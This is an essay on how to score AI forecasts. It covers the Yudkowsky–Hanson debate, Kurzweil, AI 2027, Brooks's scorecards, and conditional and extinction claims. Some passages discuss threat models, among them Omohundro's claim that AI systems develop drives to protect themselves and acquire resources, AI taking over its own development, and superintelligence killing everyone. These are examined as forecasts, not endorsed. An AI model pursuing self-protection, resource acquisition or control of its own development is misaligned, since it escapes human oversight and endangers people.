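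On the role of human knowledge, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned Go without studying human games and surpassed every earlier version. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress this way. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, then became the most general AI systems, which favours Hanson. The evidence has since moved slightly back towards Yudkowsky. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, among four drivers of progress that have kept working.

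### Four verdicts on the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead, with a range from "about the same" to a clear win for Hanson. It treats five calls as relatively easy, giving two to Yudkowsky (Cyc and emulation) and three to Hanson (sharing knowledge, sharing improvements, and computing power). But the two claims about sharing rest on nearly the same argument. Counting them as one makes it a tie, and adding the early arrival of capable AI puts Yudkowsky ahead. The total evidently depends more on how a scorer divides the debate into claims than on what happened afterwards.

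In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel judges the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly on Yudkowsky's expectation that a small team would produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and so favours Hanson. He adds in footnotes that Hanson's praise for Cyc now looks like a mistake and that some of Yudkowsky's other views were more reasonable than Hanson's. He had not reread the debate for a few years and relied on rough notes.

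In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Christiano judges that Yudkowsky clearly did better than Hanson on how soon AI would become powerful. He also considers Yudkowsky unusually good, and Hanson typical, on whether general methods would beat methods built for one domain. He sides with Hanson on large projects and the importance of scale. He finds it hard to turn either man's words into a checkable picture of the future, and wishes they had stated predictions.

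Yudkowsky considers himself the winner, saying that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because such simple designs generalised so widely. He also said that he had argued this point with Hanson, using the example that people have no special brain region for designing cars. A search of the text for *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* did not find the example, only the related claim that an AI that could do some human jobs would have to be able to learn many others. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not expected AI to get so far by scaling, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary. He was right that general AI was closer than Hanson thought but wrong about how it would get there, so his success gives little support to a forecast that relies on the same mechanism.

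The four verdicts differ mainly because each person considers different things important, and new evidence will not settle that. The commenter Zack M. Davis warned that people can explain why they were "less surprised" than those with another view almost as easily as they can defend their own view in the first place. It is safest to report the verdict on each question separately. If a scorer wants a total, they should fix the list of questions and their weights before looking at the outcomes, and have somebody from each side agree to the list.

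### Reconstructing the consensus

Beating Hanson is also weak evidence of how Yudkowsky compares with other people of the time. Hanson had his own unusual theory, and both men, unlike most people, already believed that machine intelligence would be extremely important. To compare either of them with informed opinion, a scorer has to find out what that opinion was, and each kind of source for it has gaps.

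Surveys of experts are the most direct evidence. Karnofsky notes that forecasters can now draw on surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, but these came too late to show what people expected in 1999. Hanson carried out a small survey himself, asking researchers how far their own fields had moved towards human ability in 20 years and whether progress was speeding up. Melanie Mitchell answered 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Claire Cardie and Peter Norvig answered 20% for language processing. At a constant speed, reaching human ability would take another 380 years in Mitchell's field and another 80 in Cardie and Norvig's.

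Christiano later went through the oldest answers and thought the method was "making terrible predictions all over the place". Language processing, for example, had covered much more than another 20% of the distance in about a decade. But the experts had only described past progress, on a scale that nobody had defined. Hanson assumed that the speed would stay constant, so a scorer should attribute the failed forecast to him rather than to the experts.

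Forecasting sites keep dated records, which are much more reliable than memory, but their questions can measure something other than what a scorer wants to know. David Johnston, who forecast on Metaculus's question about an early form of general AI, said his main doubt was whether anyone would bother to build a single system that handled both language tasks and games. He estimated 2034 when the community estimated 2042, and moved to 2026 after DeepMind released Gato, which did both. Part of the community's shift in 2022 was therefore about the question's wording, and Yudkowsky's complaint that Metaculus users were slow to see AI coming was only partly justified.

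For earlier periods, people often rely on recollection. In 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had read LessWrong for about nine years, gave his impression that Yudkowsky had once been at the "sooner than you think" end of the debate. People at the other end thought AGI would never arrive or never matter, and the median view was that it might be important but was 50 to 100 years away. If this is correct, Yudkowsky deserves substantial credit for taking AI seriously early. But Kokotajlo was writing after recent progress had made Yudkowsky's position look better, and he was describing a community that had formed around Yudkowsky's writing.

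Textbooks, review articles and funding reports from the right year don't rely on anyone's memory, but their writers seldom say how likely anything is and tend to leave out possibilities they consider too far-fetched to discuss. A possibility they left out could have seemed 1% or 20% likely to them. A scorer can have several readers infer a probability for the consensus, as Lehner and colleagues did for intelligence reports, and calculate a score for the full range of their estimates. Suppose a forecaster gave an event 60% and the readers' estimates for informed opinion run from 5% to 20%. The forecaster scores 1.6 to 3.6 bits more than the consensus if the event happens, and 1.0 to 1.2 bits less if it does not. Every estimate in the range gives the same answer about whether the forecaster did better than the consensus, which may be all that the scorer needs to know.

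### Todd's comparison of forecaster groups

The consensus of the people with the best general forecasting record can also be wrong. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculated that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

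Two of Todd's examples show how much the ranking depends on the question. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. He underestimated the mathematics score by much more than the superforecasters underestimated revenue.

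Todd's comparison is good evidence that informed opinion in 2025 was too conservative, since the errors run in the same direction across several groups and subjects. It is weaker evidence about which group has the best judgement. Nobody can calculate relative scores where groups answer different questions, a problem the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided by having superforecasters and experts forecast the same events. AI also progressed faster than expected, which affected almost everything Todd scored. In that situation the most optimistic group will come out ahead on benchmarks, revenue and agents, whether its members understood the reasons or had a commercial motive for optimism.

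### Credit for opposing the consensus

A forecaster can earn a positive relative score only by departing from the comparison forecast, so the method rewards people who disagree with everyone else and turn out to be right. Some of them will just be lucky. Denrell and Fang found the same problem with counting correct predictions of extreme events, but relative scores also penalize wrong predictions.

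Suppose the consensus correctly gives each of a series of independent events an 8% chance, while a contrarian always says 16%. The contrarian scores worse than the consensus by an average of 0.04 bits per question. Even so, the contrarian has an 8% chance of being ahead after one question, 21% after 20 questions and 10% after 100. To be ahead after 20 questions, the contrarian needs only three of the events to happen.

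Scorers can guard against rewarding luck by listing all of a forecaster's disagreements with the consensus. It also helps to check whether the disagreements all point the same way, because someone who is more optimistic about AI than the consensus on 20 questions has in effect made one large bet on fast progress. Yudkowsky's record is somewhat better than that, because he was right to be pessimistic about Cyc while he was optimistic about AI in general. Hanson's record is similarly mixed, with good predictions about computing power and shared designs and poor ones about Cyc and timing.

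Scorers also need to compare a prediction with the consensus at the time it was made, since an influential forecaster can change the consensus afterwards. Ngo considered the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade much stronger evidence in his favour than Garfinkel's examples were against him. The move shows that many thoughtful people found Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive. But most of them had read him, so their agreement is partly a result of his influence and cannot replace checking whether his predictions came true. Using the later consensus as the comparison would also penalise him for that influence, because he would get no credit for views he had persuaded others to hold.

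## Right event, wrong date

Many predictions about technology come true years before or after the predicted date. If a scorer marks all of these wrong, a forecaster who was off by a year gets the same score as one who predicted something impossible. But if the scorer ignores dates, any prediction that a technology will arrive counts as correct if it ever does. Comparing two forecasters on the same question also requires a date on which to settle it.

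### Four rules for late predictions

Suppose that in 1999 a forecaster says something will happen by 2009, and it happens in 2019. A scorer could apply any of four rules:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict deadline | Did it happen by 2009? | Miss |
| Fixed grace period of two years | Did it happen by 2011? | Miss |
| Additive lag | 2019 − 2009 | 10 years late |
| Ratio of actual to predicted waiting time | (2019 − 1999)/(2009 − 1999) | 2, or twice as long as predicted |

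The simplest rule is to count a prediction as wrong if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, and this is the usual rule for Brier and log scores. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong allowed two extra years because he suspected that Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a "ten years from now" format. That is a fair reason, since people seldom mean a round number to the exact year.

A short grace period can still change a score noticeably. Kurzweil's score of 86% for 2009 would have been 78% if he hadn't counted predictions that had not yet come true but that he expected to soon after. A two-year grace period is also much more lenient for a one-year forecast than for a thirty-year one. The analysts who graded old reports for Open Philanthropy avoided this problem by allowing an error of 30% of the time horizon in either direction.

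The lag and the ratio both measure the size of an error, but they have different implications for later predictions. Some readers thought that Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, his forecasts from the same book for 2019 should come true at these dates:

Lag of ten years: 2019 + 10 = 2029

Ratio of two: 1999 + 2 × 20 = 2039

Forecasts for 2009 all have the same horizon, so they cannot show whether a constant lag or a constant ratio fits better. A constant lag makes sense if one interruption, such as a funding freeze, delayed everything equally, while a constant ratio makes sense if the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress throughout. One reader of Armstrong's results gave a constant lag a 15% chance and a constant ratio 25%, which leaves 60% for neither.

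If an event has not happened, a scorer knows only the minimum lag and ratio. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil predicted unbounded life expectancy by 2011. By 2026 that prediction was at least 15 years late, with a ratio of at least 2.5. Leaving out such cases makes a forecaster look better. Suppose a forecaster predicted that five events would happen within ten years. Three took 10, 14 and 20 years, and two have not happened after 27. The average of the three is about 15 years, a ratio of 1.5. The median of all five is 20 years, a ratio of 2, regardless of whether or when the last two happen.

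### Claims that stay true

Many predictions describe a first achievement, such as a computer beating the world champion at Go. Once such a claim is true, it stays true, so a list of them can only improve with age. Suppose each item on a list has a 5% chance of coming true in any year. The share that has come true will be:

After 10 years: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After 20 years: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

After 30 years: 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

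A forecaster who gave every prediction ten more years would go from "mostly wrong" to "mostly right" without knowing anything about timing. Most of a 1999 list had come true by 2019, but this is weak evidence of foresight unless a rival's list from the same year did worse.

Claims about what people usually do can become true and then false again. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching would take place remotely by 2019. This was false in 2019, true for much of 2020 because of the pandemic, and false again once pupils returned to school. A grader who can choose the year could therefore mark the prediction right or wrong.

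Fixing the scoring date in advance prevents both problems. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade in the following edition. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. A prediction that comes true in the thirteenth month counts as a miss, which is harsh but applies equally to every prediction.

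Timing is harder to score for a long forecast that is still running. For example, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which is a good safeguard against changing the standard later. But the grader also keeps a continuously updated version, so readers can still choose a favourable date on which to quote it. A prediction rated "on track" should not count as a hit until its deadline.

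### Three of Kurzweil's claims for 2019

Kurzweil predicted that computers would be making their own art and music in every field by 2019. By 2026 anyone could have a program produce a picture, a song or a short film. Good image generators reached the public in 2022, and song generators followed within about two years. The prediction was therefore three to five years late, with a ratio of 1.15 to 1.25.

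He also predicted that most of the world's computing would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection. This was probably true by 2026, at least measured in arithmetic operations, though almost entirely because of neural networks. Nobody has a full count, but the scale of investment supports the claim. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Amazon added two million Nvidia processors to an earlier plan for one million. If the claim is now true, its ratio is at most 1.35.

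Kurzweil's third claim was that the standard way of wiring these networks would imitate evolution, with connections forming and competing to survive. This is still false, because developers choose a network's design and then adjust the strength of its connections step by step to reduce its errors. The claim seems unlikely to come true later, because Kurzweil was wrong about the method and not just the date.

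The first two claims came true sooner than either 2029 or 2039. Three examples cannot establish a pattern, especially as Armstrong's 2020 panel judged about two thirds of the 2019 predictions false or weakly false. But the examples suggest that no single correction would make every prediction on the list accurate.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described how AI might take over its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. The scenario is detailed enough to be graded before its main event is due. Kokotajlo and colleagues graded it themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimating that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace holds, everything would take about 1.5 times as long as predicted (1 ÷ 0.65).

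The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, or about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. The scenario had it reaching that level in June. Counting from April, it was only four months late but took three times as long as predicted.

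The overall figure depends on how the grades are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to combine categories, which gives 58% to 66%, because they considered computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. Their choice seems reasonable, and it made their own forecast look worse.

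In one case, forecasters grading their own predictions had to choose between a typical run of their model and the graph they had published, which contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the model run, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph. A scorer should use 0.66 for the public forecast, since readers saw the graph. The 1.04 figure is still useful for judging whether the model works.

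The authors also found most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some were easy, and they admitted that their description of how companies train AI was already true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead, but they now put its lead at zero to two months. Waiting longer does not correct this mistake, because it is about the state of the race.

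A ratio of 1.5 would move the scenario's 2027 events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, had estimated that events were running only about one month behind the scenario, with the predictions for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. If the delay stayed at one month, an event predicted for January 2027 would happen in February. But August ended only about five months after the scenario was published, so a month's delay is a ratio of 1.2. If that ratio held, the same event would happen in about May.

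The estimated pace then rose. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Three months later, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that outperforms a company's whole human research team to arrive in 2027.

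The February grade averaged many quantities, while the November estimate concerns only one, so the two don't show that everything in the scenario went from 35% too slow to five months early. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the lower end the lead could disappear. But the change shows that projecting an early ratio forward is risky, because it assumes a steady pace and the central claim of *AI 2027* was that progress would accelerate.

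Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027, the year in their scenario's title, the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought it more likely than not that AGI would take longer than in the scenario. AGI arriving in 2028 would be a miss for the published scenario, but not good evidence that they were overconfident.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Respondents to the survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. By comparison, *AI 2027* did well on revenue, and its error on SWE-bench Verified looks fairly ordinary.

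### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), another LessWrong user graded its predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
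| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

These totals are sums of the yearly rows; the grader's own total row instead gives 8 and 6 for the last two groups. The share correct falls as the horizon grows, as expected, but is still high for 2024. *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period if the reader does not check when Kokotajlo wrote it.

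In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Collier (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo had placed the American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024, but they came in 2022. Under a strict deadline, the prediction is a hit if it means "by 2024" and a miss if it means "in 2024". The lag is minus two years. An early event should not automatically earn full credit, because anyone who had relied on the forecast would have been caught unprepared.

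Kokotajlo also expected AI to become good at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Meta's program Cicero played it well in 2022. But in his story, companies would turn chatbots into useful agents by training them on games like Diplomacy, whereas real companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. Scoring the prediction as right except for a three-year error in the date would miss the larger mistake about how agents would develop.

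Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years" of other developments. He acknowledged that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, and said he had basically missed on AI propaganda, which he had expected to divide the internet into separate political camps. He thought the propaganda might be having a large effect that nobody could measure. That possibility justifies his uncertainty, but a scorer should still record a miss, because the scenario described a visible split.

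### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight. He first reviewed them a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019), and plans to do so every January until 2050. Most of the predictions take one of three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In the latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

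Few forecasters review their own work as regularly as Brooks, and he leaves the original wording and dates unchanged. But "no earlier than" gives a forecaster an advantage, because only an early event can prove the prediction wrong. Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in 2025, so the prediction is safe, and it would still be correct if they took until 2060. A high success rate therefore shows that Brooks was right to be sceptical, but not that he can predict when things will happen.

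Comparing his predictions with those of others gives fairly strong evidence for his scepticism. He collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars by industry executives, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025, and found that none had come true. This result depends on his definition of self-driving, which has caused the main dispute over his grades.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he had acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not count it as a miss, because remote staff sometimes guide the cars. He had created a category, "hemming and hawing", for products that resemble the predicted one but fall short of what companies promised.

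In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01 (2025)*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one user complained that Brooks's standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Brooks believed people intervened every mile or two, while this user had heard it was every hundred miles or more. Another user thought anyone who wanted a credible scorecard should put the predictions on an independent forecasting site.

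Brooks has a reasonable case for his reading, because people in 2018 generally expected the cars to manage without remote help, and the help affects the cost of the service. But in the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he relaxed his definition for a related prediction, that such taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. He decided to count services with remote operators, since even those would not reach 50 cities in time. Under that definition, the prediction for 2032 is a clear miss. A scorer should apply one definition to both predictions or report the results under each.

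That summer Brooks also scored seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before they were due. He is very likely right about the taxis, because Waymo aimed to reach ten cities in 2026 and would then need to add 40 in 2027. But a score given early is still a forecast, and nothing would be lost by waiting until the end of 2027.

The wording also affects whether some of Brooks's successes count. He predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and credited himself when large language models became famous in 2023. He admitted that the date was lucky and that he had not known what the next big thing would be. Language models, however, are a form of deep learning, as his own description of them makes clear. He was right that something big would arrive in that period, but on a literal reading the prediction has not come true.

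His strictness can also lower his own score. He expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and marked himself as too optimistic because language models still lacked a proper lasting memory. A more lenient grader might have given him at least partial credit, because some chatbots store facts about their users.

### When the date is the whole error

How much a wrong date matters depends on what people would have done with the right one. Suppose an AI that surpasses humans arrives in 2028. For Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of 2020, the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait would be 29/21, or about 1.4. For a rival forecast of 2060 made the same year, it would be 29/61, or about 0.5, which is a bigger error because AI would have arrived in about half the predicted time. Yudkowsky's date would have been more useful to a student choosing a field of research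 in 1999.

The date matters much more when it is the reason for acting immediately. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. An August 2026 article listed by the AI Forecast Ledger found that AI had changed radiologists' work but not replaced them. Someone who began specialist training in 2016 could have been practising for several years by the time of that article. If AI replaces radiologists in 2040, Hinton will have been right about the technology, but hospitals that followed his advice would have been short of radiologists for many years.

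The same is true of claims that a danger is imminent. Yudkowsky's forecast of transformative nanotechnology by 2010 implied that humanity had about a decade to prevent its own extinction. If that technology arrives in 2060, the forecast will still have been wrong about the date, which made it urgent. A warning that humanity would need safeguards at some point in the century would have been much less striking, but it would still be unresolved today.

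How much a delay matters depends on the decision that relied on the forecast. Lifland and colleagues argue that, if AI is about to surpass human researchers in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or substantially slow its development. If AI surpasses human researchers in 2030 instead, someone who retrained to work on AI safety because of the forecast will have lost little and may be glad of the extra time. A government that stopped development in early 2027 would have given up three years of possible benefits and might find it harder to win support for a second pause. A scorer should therefore report how late the event was and separately grade any advice that depended on the date.

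## Conditional, untriggered and unfalsifiable claims

If a predicted event happens late, the prediction can still be graded. But many claims about AI are never graded, because they depend on something that may not happen or because nobody would be left to grade them if they came true.

### Four types of prediction

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) use "prediction" for anything that constrains people's expectations of the future. This includes negative claims, since someone who accepts that perpetual motion machines are impossible expects a future without them. They sort predictions about AI into four types. The first two columns of the table are theirs, and the third adds what would count against each example.

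| Type | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test (pass for a person in conversation) by 2000 | 2000 ends and no AI has passed |
| Scenarios | If human-level AI arrives and is cheap and easily copied, mass unemployment will follow | Such an AI exists for years and unemployment stays ordinary |
| Plans | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce an AI | Somebody carries out the whole plan and it fails |
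| Issues and metastatements | Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge | Somebody builds one without it |

Only a timeline can be scored simply by waiting for its date. A plan can fail only if somebody tries it, and even then its wording may leave the failure open to dispute. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference as a plan. The organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. These problems turned out to be far harder than they expected, but the proposal promised progress on only "one or more" of them, so a literal reader could still defend it.

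Metastatements need the most care. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if nobody programmed them to. Armstrong and colleagues split this into a weak claim, that an ordinary AI could develop such drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim almost certainly true but thought the strong one needed further assumptions. A single AI that acquires resources without being programmed to would confirm the weak claim, but no number of AIs that don't would refute it. Testing the strong claim requires a representative sample of AI designs.

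They also tried to extract predictions from arguments that seem to make none. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Searle concluded in 1980 that a computer running a program would not understand anything either, however well it performed. From the intuitions behind this argument, Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions:

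- Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- The symbolic AI programs of Searle's time will not succeed.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does, other things being equal.

They judged the first two correct and the third too early to call. The prediction about symbolic programs can fairly be counted as correct. The one about philosophy is hedged with "may", and although they cite the move away from symbolic AI as proof, that move doesn't show that philosophy caused it. The prediction about brain-like components looks doubtful now that the best AI runs on ordinary chips, but its condition that other things be equal hasn't been met, because far more money went into the chips. Extracting predictions is a good way to get ideas out of old papers, but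 Searle had explicitly put no limit on what computers could do, so none of these predictions belongs in his record.

### When the condition decides the score

A conditional prediction gives a probability p that B will follow if A happens. The scorer grades p in the usual way if A happens and records no score if it never does.

This rule keeps the Brier score proper. Suppose A has a chance a of happening, and the forecaster believes that B would then follow with probability q. The expected score is:

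a × [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

Since *a* only multiplies the rest, the forecaster still does best by announcing *p* = *q*, provided the announcement does not affect whether *A* happens.

The unemployment scenario in the table comes from a 1994 article by Hanson. Suppose that a forecaster gives it 80%, and that a scorer has defined "human-level" as able to do nearly every desk job and "mass unemployment" as a rate above 20% within five years. (Armstrong and Sotala's summary has no such numbers.)

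- **The condition comes true.** If unemployment reaches 25% because of AI, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.04. If it stays at 6%, the score is 0.64.
- **The condition does not come true.** There is no score. Even if a banking crisis pushes unemployment to 25%, the forecaster gets no credit, because the claim was about the effects of AI.
- **People dispute whether it came true.** This is roughly the situation in late 2026. AI is easy to copy and cheap to run for many tasks, but it beats experts at some kinds of work and fails at others that ordinary employees manage. There is no mass unemployment. A critic can call this a miss, and a defender can answer that human-level AI has not arrived.

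The defender may be right, but would probably have accepted the same AI as human-level if unemployment had soared. The scorer should therefore first decide whether the condition was met, ideally with raters who see evidence about AI and none about jobs. If the raters still disagree, the scorer can report both results, "no score" and "0.64". If three raters out of ten thought the condition had come true, counting the claim as 30% of a miss would present a disagreement about words as a measurement.

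A defender of the scenario should perhaps also expect some people to lose their jobs to an AI that does half of all desk work cheaply. This prediction is worth checking, but it is new, so Hanson's record should not include it.

Forecasters often imply that they expect the condition to come true, especially when they urge people to prepare for it. If the text supports this reading, the scorer should grade that expectation as a separate prediction. Without this rule, a forecaster could warn for years about an event that never happens and keep a clean record. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of human-level AI by a certain date, and an 80% chance of mass unemployment if it arrives. If the AI doesn't arrive by then, the 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the conditional forecast isn't scored.

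### The condition in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares state their central claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence. *Book Review*, a long discussion of the book, quotes the full version, which covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The reviewer agrees with the claim after adding "probably" before "dies".

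It may be hard to tell when this condition has been met. In one passage, Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. In another, they describe it as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every sort of prediction and steering (bringing about chosen outcomes). An AI slightly better than the best people at nearly everything would fit the first description but not the second. If humanity survived such an AI, a scorer using the first description would mark the prediction wrong, while one using the second would treat it as untested.

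The clause about techniques raises a similar problem, since AI methods change every year. If a superintelligence were built and proved harmless, a defender of the claim could say that the builders had moved beyond the methods of 2025. The phrase "anything remotely like" makes this excuse harder to use, because it covers a great deal. It would help to state now which changes in method would put a system outside the claim.

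If the reviewer's "probably" means 70%, humanity's survival after somebody builds superintelligence would give the prediction a Brier score of 0.49, compared with 0.98 for a forecast of 99%. Until somebody builds it, a year without a catastrophe doesn't count for or against either forecast.

### Claims that can fail only slowly

An unconditional warning of extinction loses some support each year it doesn't come true. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone within 30 years, spread evenly over the period, and another gives 3%. A reader who initially thinks them equally likely to be right should put the first forecaster's chance of being right at 41% after ten safe years, 29% after twenty and 9% after thirty, but most decisions about AI have to be made long before then.

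The opposite result would leave nobody to record it, and this breaks the scoring rule. If the forecaster believes that extinction has probability q and announces p, survivors can only ever calculate the score for survival. The expected penalty is:

(1 − q) × p²

This is lowest at p = 0, whatever q is. A forecaster who cared only about their track record would therefore forecast zero risk, even while privately expecting extinction. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem because the chance of being scored depends on A, while the forecast is about B.

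Claims about what AI "can" do have the reverse bias, because they can come true but never fail. One LessWrong user went through the first post on MIRI's blog, from 2007, and listed what it implied an AI could do, including making money, being charismatic and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The user thought these predictions had aged very well but had been unfalsifiable, since a dull chatbot would not have shown that no AI could ever have charisma. When an AI does one of these things, the claim deserves some credit against people who thought it impossible. But it should not be included in a hit rate, because it could never have counted as a miss.

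### Endpoints and paths

When asked for earlier, checkable predictions, Yudkowsky answers that the end of a process can be easier to foresee than the route, a position he took in his 2021 discussions with Christiano. A defender later summarised it by saying that people could use physics to predict a Moon probe long before they could say when it would launch or what rockets would be able to do in five years. On this view, Yudkowsky never claimed to know how AI would change from year to year. In the book, he and Soares write that "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints" and call the result of building superintelligence soon an "easy call" for someone with enough background knowledge.

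They support this with analogies. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, uses the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two more analogies from the introduction. Nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but a person who buys one ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will end up in a glass of hot water, but the ice will certainly melt.

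These examples show that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists know this because they have watched huge numbers of atoms decay. Likewise, Stockfish has won countless games, and lottery organisers publish the odds. In each case, confidence about the endpoint comes from earlier tests on the same kind of system, and there have been no such tests of superintelligence.

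Barnett made a related objection to the chess analogy in a LessWrong discussion. Chess has two players, fixed rules and an agreed meaning of "win". The analogy assumes that humanity and AI would be two opposing sides, that the AI would want to win, and that winning would mean killing everyone rather than, for example, owning more. He accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but disputed that this justifies a probability of doom above 80%.

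In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), colleagues at the AI company Mechanize, answer critics of their work. They argue that a theory with predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, yet maintained afterwards that their theory had always fitted the evidence. One reader replied that some dangerous behaviour cannot appear until AI is very capable, so its absence now proves little, and that a logical argument can be sound without experiments.

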